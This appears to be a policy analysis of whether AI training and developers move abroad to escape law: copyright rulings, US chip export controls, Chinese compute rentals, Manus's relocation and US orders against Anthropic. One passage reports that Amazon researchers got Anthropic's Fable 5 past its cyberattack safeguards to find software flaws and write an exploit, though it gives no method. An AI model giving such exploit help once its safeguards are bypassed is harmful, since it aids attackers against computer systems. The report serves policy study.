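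Stability tried to get Getty's training claim thrown out in 2023, but the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, let it go to trial. Getty dropped the claim in June 2025, after more than two years of litigation and after the witnesses had given evidence, and accepted that there was no evidence of any training or development in the UK. When the judge formally dismissed the claim in December 2025, she wanted the order to record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided it (High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)). The case therefore did not settle whether unlicensed training inside Britain infringes copyright.

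Getty still had a claim about the finished model. British law forbids importing or trading in an "infringing copy", and an imported article can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. This rule stops publishers from printing pirated books abroad and shipping them to British shops. Getty argued that it should also apply to a model trained abroad on Getty's photographs.

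Smith agreed in part. She held that an article need not be a physical object, so an electronic file can be an infringing copy, but it must contain a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held someone else's data. Stable Diffusion never met that test, because both sides agreed that its weights, the numbers set during training, did not store any of Getty's pictures. Getty's barrister warned that companies could do their copying abroad and import the results. Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant the law to cover a model that was not a copy.

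If she was wrong about that, she added, downloading the weights to a computer in Britain would count as importing the model, and people there may have done so millions of times. Using a model on a server abroad would not, because no copy enters the country.

This distinction probably matters more to frontier developers than the main ruling does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. If they train and host outside Britain, they are safe from this kind of claim under either reading of the law. A different result on appeal would mainly expose developers that publish their weights and anyone who runs a model on British servers. It could also push some hosting out of Britain without attracting any training.

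Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the point "both novel and important". Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Since the appeal concerns only the imported model, it cannot settle the law on training in Britain.

The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can train abroad and UK copyright law "will not reach them". That is right about the act of training, at least as the High Court left the law, but a developer that trains abroad can still be liable for what its model contains or produces. A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as copying. A language model that can recite its training data might be an infringing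 copy even under Smith's test. Getty also won a limited trade mark claim because some versions of Stable Diffusion put Getty watermarks on images generated for British users. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright.

### The EU's attempt to close the gap

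The EU saw the same problem while drafting the AI Act. If European publishers opted out of training, developers could copy their work in the United States. Article 53 of the Act therefore requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, states that this duty applies wherever the copying took place. The stated aim is to prevent a developer from gaining an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

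On that reading, the Act changes a rule that depends on where a model is trained into one that depends on where it is sold. A developer could train in Virginia but would have to respect a French newspaper's opt-out to sell the model in France.

However, a recital only explains a law. The EU's top court has long held that recitals have no binding force and cannot override the articles. The article itself mentions only a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not normally govern copying in the United States. Sceptics conclude that a developer that trains entirely in the United States has no opt-outs to respect. Others reply that the duty comes from the AI Act, which sets conditions for selling in Europe, and that the article would achieve very little if developers could avoid it by renting servers abroad.

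The reply seems to capture the EU's intent better, but it is legally weaker. Even if it prevails, it gives publishers less than a copyright claim would. The European Commission can fine a developer for an inadequate policy, but a newspaper cannot use Article 53 to claim damages for copying that was legal where it happened.

Many developers have voluntarily accepted part of the duty by signing the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to obey the standard signals websites use to turn away web crawlers. Publishers in Europe may therefore get more protection from these commitments than from the disputed recital.

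### What Britain decided

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception like the EU's, which would let companies train on published works unless the owner opted out. In its 2025 response, OpenAI told the government that developers choose their training sites strategically, and argued for a broad exception without an opt-out. The claim is plausible and OpenAI is in a position to know, but it also stood to gain from the reform it requested. Its general statement is therefore weak evidence about why any particular training run took place where it did.

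Most of the 11,520 responses came from the creative industries, and most respondents rejected the proposal. Some AI companies disliked it too, because it would still have been stricter than the rules in competing countries. HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* summarises recommendations from the House of Lords, which opposed any exception for commercial data mining and wanted developers to pay for licences.

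On 18 March 2026 the UK government gave up its preferred option for copyright reform without choosing another. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says ministers will not reform the law until they are confident that the changes will help both the economy and creators. The government expects permissive laws in the United States, the EU and Japan to encourage AI development there, but is unsure whether changing British law would attract much investment.

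The British government had also considered requiring any model on the British market to comply with British copyright law, wherever its developer trained it. This would remove the advantage of training abroad. But developers might withhold models from Britain if licences cost more than the market was worth, and officials had too little data on either figure to say how likely that was. They cited Meta's decision to keep a Llama model out of the EU as an example, although data protection law probably explains that decision better than copyright law does. They also noted that the EU's transparency rules had not caused leading developers to withdraw.

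### Has copyright moved a training run?

No public evidence shows that a developer placed a frontier training run in one country because of another's copyright law. The closest case is Stable Diffusion, which Stability, an English company, trained on a cluster abroad, and so escaped a British copyright claim. But nothing in the judgment suggests that Stability chose the cluster for that reason, and large clusters were scarce in Britain anyway.

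The British government believes that current law "effectively prohibits" training large general-purpose models in the UK, but its evidence is mostly indirect. It points out that British companies' share of notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and zero in 2025. The law did not become stricter over that period. It may have become a greater obstacle as models came to need far more text, but so did Britain's shortage of computing power and its expensive electricity, which the government also mentions. The figures also depend on how one assigns models to countries. The *AI Index* evidently counts most of the work of Google DeepMind's London staff as American, since it lists far more models from Google than from all of Europe.

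The UK Government also cites a survey in which around a third of British AI start-ups said they were considering relocation. More than 25% gave funding and a larger market as reasons, and just over 10% mentioned regulation, of which copyright is only one part. The survey does not show how many firms actually moved. Small firms that adapt existing models may still be affected more by the law than frontier developers are, because they are less able to arrange training abroad.

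Permissive copyright law is not enough to attract frontier training. Japan and Singapore have had some of the world's most permissive rules for years, yet only about eight of the 95 notable models in the 2025 list came from outside the United States, China, South Korea and Europe. Strict law on paper does not necessarily keep training out either, if a country has the chips, the money and little interest in enforcing the law. China has no explicit copyright exception for commercial training and still ranks second on that list.

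None of this rules out a smaller effect. A developer choosing between two sites with equal access to electricity and chips would have good reason to avoid the British one, and nobody outside the company would hear about it. The choice may never come up, because American developers already have most of their computing power in the United States, where courts have so far tended to accept training as fair use.

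A final American ruling against fair use would be a much better test, because it would give developers a reason to train in Japan and researchers could see whether they moved. The ruling would have to cover training itself, not just pirated sources, and developers would need enough chips in Japan to make moving worthwhile. Even then, developers might prefer to pay for licences. If a licence for all the text they needed cost $1 billion and moving delayed a 300-megawatt site by a year, staying would be about $500 million cheaper.

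## Chinese AI companies that moved firms or training abroad

The evidence that export controls have moved AI training abroad is much stronger than the evidence that copyright law has. American rules keep the best AI chips out of China, so Chinese developers rent those chips in other countries and train there. The Chinese start-up Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. The American rules are meant to protect national security, not to make AI safer, and they are much harsher than any existing AI safety law. Their effects are still useful evidence of how quickly AI work can move abroad and what governments can do about it.

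### American limits on chips and investment

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A seller needs a licence to ship them to China, or to a company headquartered there that wants to use them in another country. In practice, this bars Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips, which are among Nvidia's most powerful.

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on exporting the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China and began considering applications case by case. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By November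 several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, but around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, was withholding approval for large imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

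China's import limits also affect where Chinese companies put their compute. US licences allowed each approved company up to 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A Chinese company that trains on H200s in Malaysia may therefore be responding to Chinese rules as well as American ones.

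Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has also banned Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold the EU uses for its heavier duties. Investors must notify the Treasury about deals involving some smaller models. Congress wrote these restrictions into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to issue new rules. The restrictions give Chinese founders who want American money a reason to base their companies outside China.

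### Who trains abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips they were not allowed to buy, because export rules applied to the movement of the hardware. If a Malaysian data centre bought Nvidia chips legally and kept them, a team in Beijing could send it a training job over the internet. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on Wallstreetcn from the Chinese business magazine Caijing, explains that such rentals were mostly lawful, though not for companies on US sanctions lists. Several people in the data centre industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training models abroad and running them at home, since weaker chips are good enough for running them.

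The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia. It described DeepSeek as an exception that trained in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before US export controls tightened.

The most detailed reports concern Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in several tests. Days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that it had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", referring to a product in Nvidia's Blackwell line. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

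The official said only that Moonshot "likely" trained K3 in Thailand, and an official who wants tighter controls has a reason to emphasise such cases. But later reports also describe Moonshot seeking compute abroad. In early November it was reportedly seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Later that month it dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

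That deal was small by the standards of leading American developers. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, $150 million would rent about 4,300 chips for a year, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

### How much compute is abroad

In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese companies rent 23% of their computing power abroad in 2026. The share could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas demand is in Southeast Asia, she writes, which would mean the region provides roughly 15% of all the compute Chinese companies use. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, which is compatible with the 23% figure if smuggling contributes about as much as renting.

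These figures do not measure leakage, because ByteDance would need foreign data centres to serve TikTok's hundreds of millions of users outside China even if the United States had no chip controls. But if companies prefer to train abroad and run models at home, the share of Chinese frontier training that takes place abroad could be well above 23%, and no public data show the actual share.

Estimates of Chinese companies' data centre capacity abroad are also imprecise. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. Contracted capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to research quoted by Wallstreetcn, but American companies have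 also been expanding there.

Still, the controls are very probably the main reason for training abroad. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. A developer would need 2.2 to 4 times as many chips to match a cluster of H100s, even before allowing for the difficulty of linking more chips together. No AI safety law in force raises the cost of training by anything close to that much.

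### The rule of November 2026

The United States restricted these rentals four years after it introduced the chip controls. The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buy advanced American chips for use in China | Seller needs a US licence | Seller needs a US licence |
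| Buy them for its own data centre abroad | Seller needs a US licence | Seller needs a US licence |
| Rent a large number of them in someone else's data centre abroad | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed to supply or use the chips for this purpose |

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule applies to the chips because the Bureau already had power over American technology abroad. A data centre that takes on such a customer after receiving the chips needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. Systems that recommend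 products or videos are exempt.

The threshold is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance" according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one. A Chinese company could stay below the threshold and still rent enough chips for research and small models, but not for frontier training.

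The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. Singapore's government responded that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round foreign laws, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

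Chinese companies reacted quickly, and some acted before the rule appeared. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that some were trying to reserve chips abroad because they feared new restrictions. Moonshot abandoned its Indonesian deal within days of the announcement. Moonshot's withdrawal is much better evidence of a rule's effect than a public threat to leave, because the company gave up something it wanted and the timing fits.

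It is too early to know where the affected training will go. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and some Chinese companies may get permission. Others may use Chinese chips, train smaller models or delay their plans. The rule may also change, and could become part of a bargain, because the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. It appeared as President Trump left for China to meet President Xi Jinping, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted that Trump often takes such action before these meetings.

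Congress may make the restrictions more durable. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. The Senate had not voted on the bill by mid-November. According to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026), lawmakers were also trying to add export controls to the annual defence bill.

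### Manus moves to Singapore

Unlike Moonshot, Manus moved its headquarters. Its Chinese parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports. That summer the company became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Chinese media reported in July that about 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China would move to Singapore and most of the others would lose their jobs.

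The move therefore took only a few months, but about two-thirds of the Chinese staff apparently did not go. The company was young, made software and had no data centres.

Manus told Chinese media that it was adjusting some teams to operate more efficiently, which may explain the layoffs but not why the company chose Singapore. American investment rules are a plausible reason. In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at about $500 million, and Semafor reported that the US Treasury was asking whether the deal fell under the new limits. Manus also wanted customers abroad and relied partly on Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Any of these would have been a reason to leave even if China had no AI regulation.

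Manus built its agent on models that other companies had trained, so its departure did not move frontier training out of China. Moonshot reportedly moved training abroad but kept its headquarters in Beijing.

### China's response

Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its value that spring. Meta announced that Manus would no longer have Chinese owners or operate in China. Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

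In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during its review of the company's sale. In April Chinese authorities blocked the sale on national security grounds and ordered the companies to undo it, although the buyer was American and Manus was by then a Singapore company.

Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. The state-owned newspaper China Daily called the reversal of such a prominent international deal rare in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

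By early September Manus was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It was still based in Singapore, so China had reversed the sale but not the move. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make Tencent the company's largest shareholder. That would give a Chinese company a large stake in Manus without bringing any of its staff back to China.

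China probably had influence over Manus because the company and its buyer, Meta, still had ties to the country. Manus's founders were Chinese citizens, and if the travel report is right, at least two of them were in China during the review. The company had also developed its early technology there. Meta risked losing business, since advertisers based in China provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. China could not have relied on the same pressure if Manus had found a buyer with no business in China and its founders had stayed abroad.

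China has also tried to keep people from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Other reports that spring described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees. These measures don't stop companies from training models in Malaysia, but they make it harder for research teams to move to where their chips are.

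### Fewer ways out

The BIS rule could make moving a headquarters abroad more attractive. Before November, Moonshot could stay in Beijing and rent Blackwell chips elsewhere. Now access to large foreign clusters depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so Chinese founders have a new reason to start their companies outside China. Moving the headquarters alone would not be enough, because BIS also requires data centres to check for Chinese ownership and control.

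Founders can still leave China after its order against Manus, but investors now have to consider that China might block a sale to an American company. Venture capitalists make much of their money from such sales, so the order could discourage founders from starting in China and moving later. It could also encourage them to leave before they have hired anyone or developed technology that the Chinese government might want to keep. One case is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

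Few governments could copy both responses. China could act against Manus because it still had power over the founders and something the buyer wanted, and the United States could restrict chip rentals in Johor because the chips depend on American technology. A country that passed an AI safety law without similar leverage could find it much harder to stop a developer from training abroad, though it could still set conditions for selling the model at home. Even the United States took four years to restrict the rentals, and its rule will work only if BIS can find out who is using the chips.

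## US restrictions on Anthropic in 2026 and whether a developer can leave

The United States also restricts its own developers, and it restricted Anthropic twice in 2026. The Pentagon shut the company out of defence work in March, and the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models in June. British and Austrian officials saw a chance to attract the company to Europe. Anthropic has expanded in London but kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

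This pressure was much heavier than any AI safety law in force, so the fact that Anthropic stayed is useful evidence. But it is hard to tell whether the company stayed by choice, because the US government could probably have stopped it from leaving.

### The Pentagon's designation

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said he would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon and its contractors.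 He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised in early March. Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
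|---|---|---|
| First ruling | Blocked the designation temporarily on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Final ruling | Blocked it permanently on 27 August | Upheld it by 2–1 on 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticism | Claude's built-in limits posed a real security risk |

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so the rulings do not formally contradict each other. Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focused on the limits that Anthropic trains into the model. Those limits had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over an overseas military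 operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

MeriTalk reported that Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request, but the court had not decided by 20 November.

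The designation limited who could buy from Anthropic but did not restrict where it could train its models. Moving abroad would not have helped, because the Pentagon is unlikely to trust a foreign supplier more than an American one. Investors' valuation of the company also rose, from $380 billion in the spring, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, to $965 billion by June, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

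### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for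 everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government said it was concerned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that, before the order, Amazon's chief executive complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency BIS, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

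According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic then tested other models, several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. The company said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

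Both accounts can be true, because the bypass Amazon found could be minor even if the government was right to worry about the model behind the safeguards. But if the bypass was the main reason for the order, Anthropic's tests suggest the order did little for security, since foreigners could get the same help from models that remained available.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations and to its foreign staff. He lifted the rest of the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and promised officials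 earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later.

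### Offers from London and Vienna

Soon after the Pentagon dispute became public, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, invited Anthropic to expand in the city. British officials then drew up proposals for a larger London office and a dual listing, in which Anthropic would sell shares on stock exchanges in both London and the US. According to City AM, the officials planned to present the proposals to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May.

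Anthropic announced new London offices for 800 people in mid-April, before that visit, when it had just over 200 staff there. A researcher at the think tank Chatham House told Shehadi, in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, that the dispute with the Pentagon might have sped up the expansion, but that Britain's taxes and skilled workers could have led to it within a few years anyway. OpenAI, which had no such dispute, signalled in the same week that it would more than double its own British workforce. Anthropic's growth in London can therefore be explained without the dispute.

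The dual listing has not happened. On 26 October, Anthropic filed for its first public share sale and named only the Nasdaq exchange in New York (Anthropic, 2026).

Austria's offer was more ambitious but less specific. In late June its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, urged the European Commission to explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that he promised legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how the move would work. Europe's lack of large AI data centres would also have been a problem.

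The talks that followed were about access to Mythos. On 1 July the Commission said it would "intensify" discussions with Anthropic because the EU's cybersecurity agency still could not use the model, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Two weeks later a European Parliament committee invited Anthropic's head of public policy to a hearing, but the company sent a member of its technical staff instead. White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, quotes a Dutch member's conclusion that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe". Anthropic would probably have sent someone more senior if it had been considering a move to Europe.

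A larger London office does not amount to leaving the US, because Anthropic's managers, most of its computing power and access to its models remain under American control. Expanding abroad can even make a company more vulnerable to orders like the one in June, which restricted foreign nationals' access to models. Until Lutnick exempted Anthropic's staff, the company had to cut off foreign employees, such as British engineers in London, from its best models.

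Langdock, a small Berlin AI company whose software gives businesses access to other developers' models, moved its parent company from the United States to Germany in 2026. It had no frontier models or large stocks of chips to take with it, so its move is a poor guide to what Anthropic could do.

### How Washington could stop a departure

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily block a frontier developer's departure and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape American power altogether. Such a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and model weights with it. If it moved its headquarters to London but kept renting Amazon's chips in Indiana, the US government could order Amazon to cut it off.

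Chips would be the easiest of these for the government to stop. The president can change export rules without Congress, and taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them. A frontier developer could not move its chips secretly, according to Redwood, because it would need to move millions and smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can also block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest if he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood expects this power to cover a company's money and its model weights. Breaking either set of rules is a crime, so banks, cloud providers and shipping firms would have strong reasons not to help a developer leave.

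The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood thinks it would then lose its place at the frontier. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Chip makers elsewhere depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company. The company would also lose its American investors, and any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer.

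The argument also depends on political will. Redwood compares the shock of such a departure to that of Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, moving to Canada. Democrats and Republicans both treat the country's lead in AI as a matter of national security, so Redwood expects most officials and members of Congress to support blocking an AI developer's move abroad.

The order of 12 June makes that prediction more convincing. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw its best models worldwide within hours by sending one letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). If the government will go that far over a flaw in a model's safeguards, it would probably go further to stop the developer from leaving.

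Redwood's legal claims are less certain. It writes that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal, but Commerce does not currently enforce any general control on model weights. Commerce could impose one on a single company by letter, as it did in June. Its legal case would be stronger than in June, because sending weights abroad transfers the technology itself, while answering a user's question does not. IEEPA does not let the president block "informational materials", which arguably include AI models, according to the Harvard Law Review. A company might eventually win in court, but could lose months at the frontier while waiting.

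### Chip sales and data centres abroad

Critics of Redwood's argument say the US government might let a developer leave, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China. Redwood replies that chip sales earn money for American companies, and that officials can tighten the rules later, as they did for Chinese companies in November. A developer that left would take its profits with it and would be hard to bring back.

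This reply holds for a company's headquarters but not for its data centres. Nvidia and American cloud companies profit when an American developer builds in the Gulf, and the US government has encouraged such projects. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. xAI announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia that November.

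These plans are large but a small part of the total. OpenAI's Stargate project aims to build 10 gigawatts in the United States, so the Abu Dhabi site would be a tenth of that size. Redwood found no good estimate of where each frontier developer's compute is, but most AI compute and the largest known training sites are still in the United States.

Energy, capital and speed explain the Gulf sites better than law does. The United Arab Emirates can provide power and permits quickly, and MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, is one of Stargate's funders. The United States has no federal AI safety law that a developer could escape by building in the Gulf. In return, the Emirates agreed to fund American data centres at least as large as those it hosts at home.

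Shehadi reports that OpenAI withdrew from a data centre project in north-east England in April 2026 because of high energy costs and concerns about future copyright law. OpenAI had planned to use the site mainly to run models for British customers, so its withdrawal doesn't show that copyright law moved a frontier training run. Only days later, however, OpenAI announced plans to increase its staff in Britain.

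The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have limited how much compute American companies could hold abroad. It offered approved companies general permission to build data centres in many countries. In return, an American company would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home and put no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The United Arab Emirates was not in that group, so a company could have placed a gigawatt there only if it had more than 14 gigawatts in total.

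The cap never applied, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes it as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, an American developer can now hold any share of its compute abroad if it gets the necessary export licences.

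Other critics doubt that a company needs to move its chips, since it could put its headquarters in Europe and keep renting American data centres. That might free it from a law that applied only to companies based in the United States, but not from one that covered training there, and the US government could still cut off its access to the chips. The critics add that, over several years, the location of today's chips will matter less than where companies install new ones, most of which come from factories in Asia. But the US government has power over those chips too. Its November rule on Chinese companies covers data centres anywhere in the world.

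### Threats to leave, and slower ways out

If Redwood is right, an American developer cannot credibly threaten to leave the country over a federal safety law. A threat to leave California is more credible, because these federal powers do not apply to a move to Texas. A developer can also credibly threaten to put its next data centre in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, as long as Washington keeps approving the chip exports.

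Anthropic is not known to have threatened to leave during either dispute. It sued the Pentagon, and Amodei offered to help the department switch to another supplier. After the June order it sent senior staff to Washington and accepted the government's terms. Anthropic may have stayed because leaving was impossible or because it never wanted to leave. Either explanation fits these events, so the case only weakly supports Redwood's argument about what the government could prevent.

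Redwood also assumes that the president would want to keep the company under American rules. That is likely if the developer is fleeing the president's own orders, but less certain if it is fleeing a strict safety law that Congress passed and the White House dislikes. In that case, officials who sided with the developers could approve more chip exports to the Gulf, and training could move there while the headquarters stayed in San Francisco. If the law applied only to training inside the United States, this would be leakage, but the government would have no corporate departure to block.

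The same could happen gradually without anyone planning it. If a developer with five gigawatts of compute in the United States built its next five abroad, half its compute would be overseas, even though no chips had left the country. Redwood expects a backlash even against gradual moves. So far, though, the government has dropped the only rule that set a limit and has promoted the largest foreign site. The government would still have power over the chips abroad, because they need American software, support and eventually replacements.

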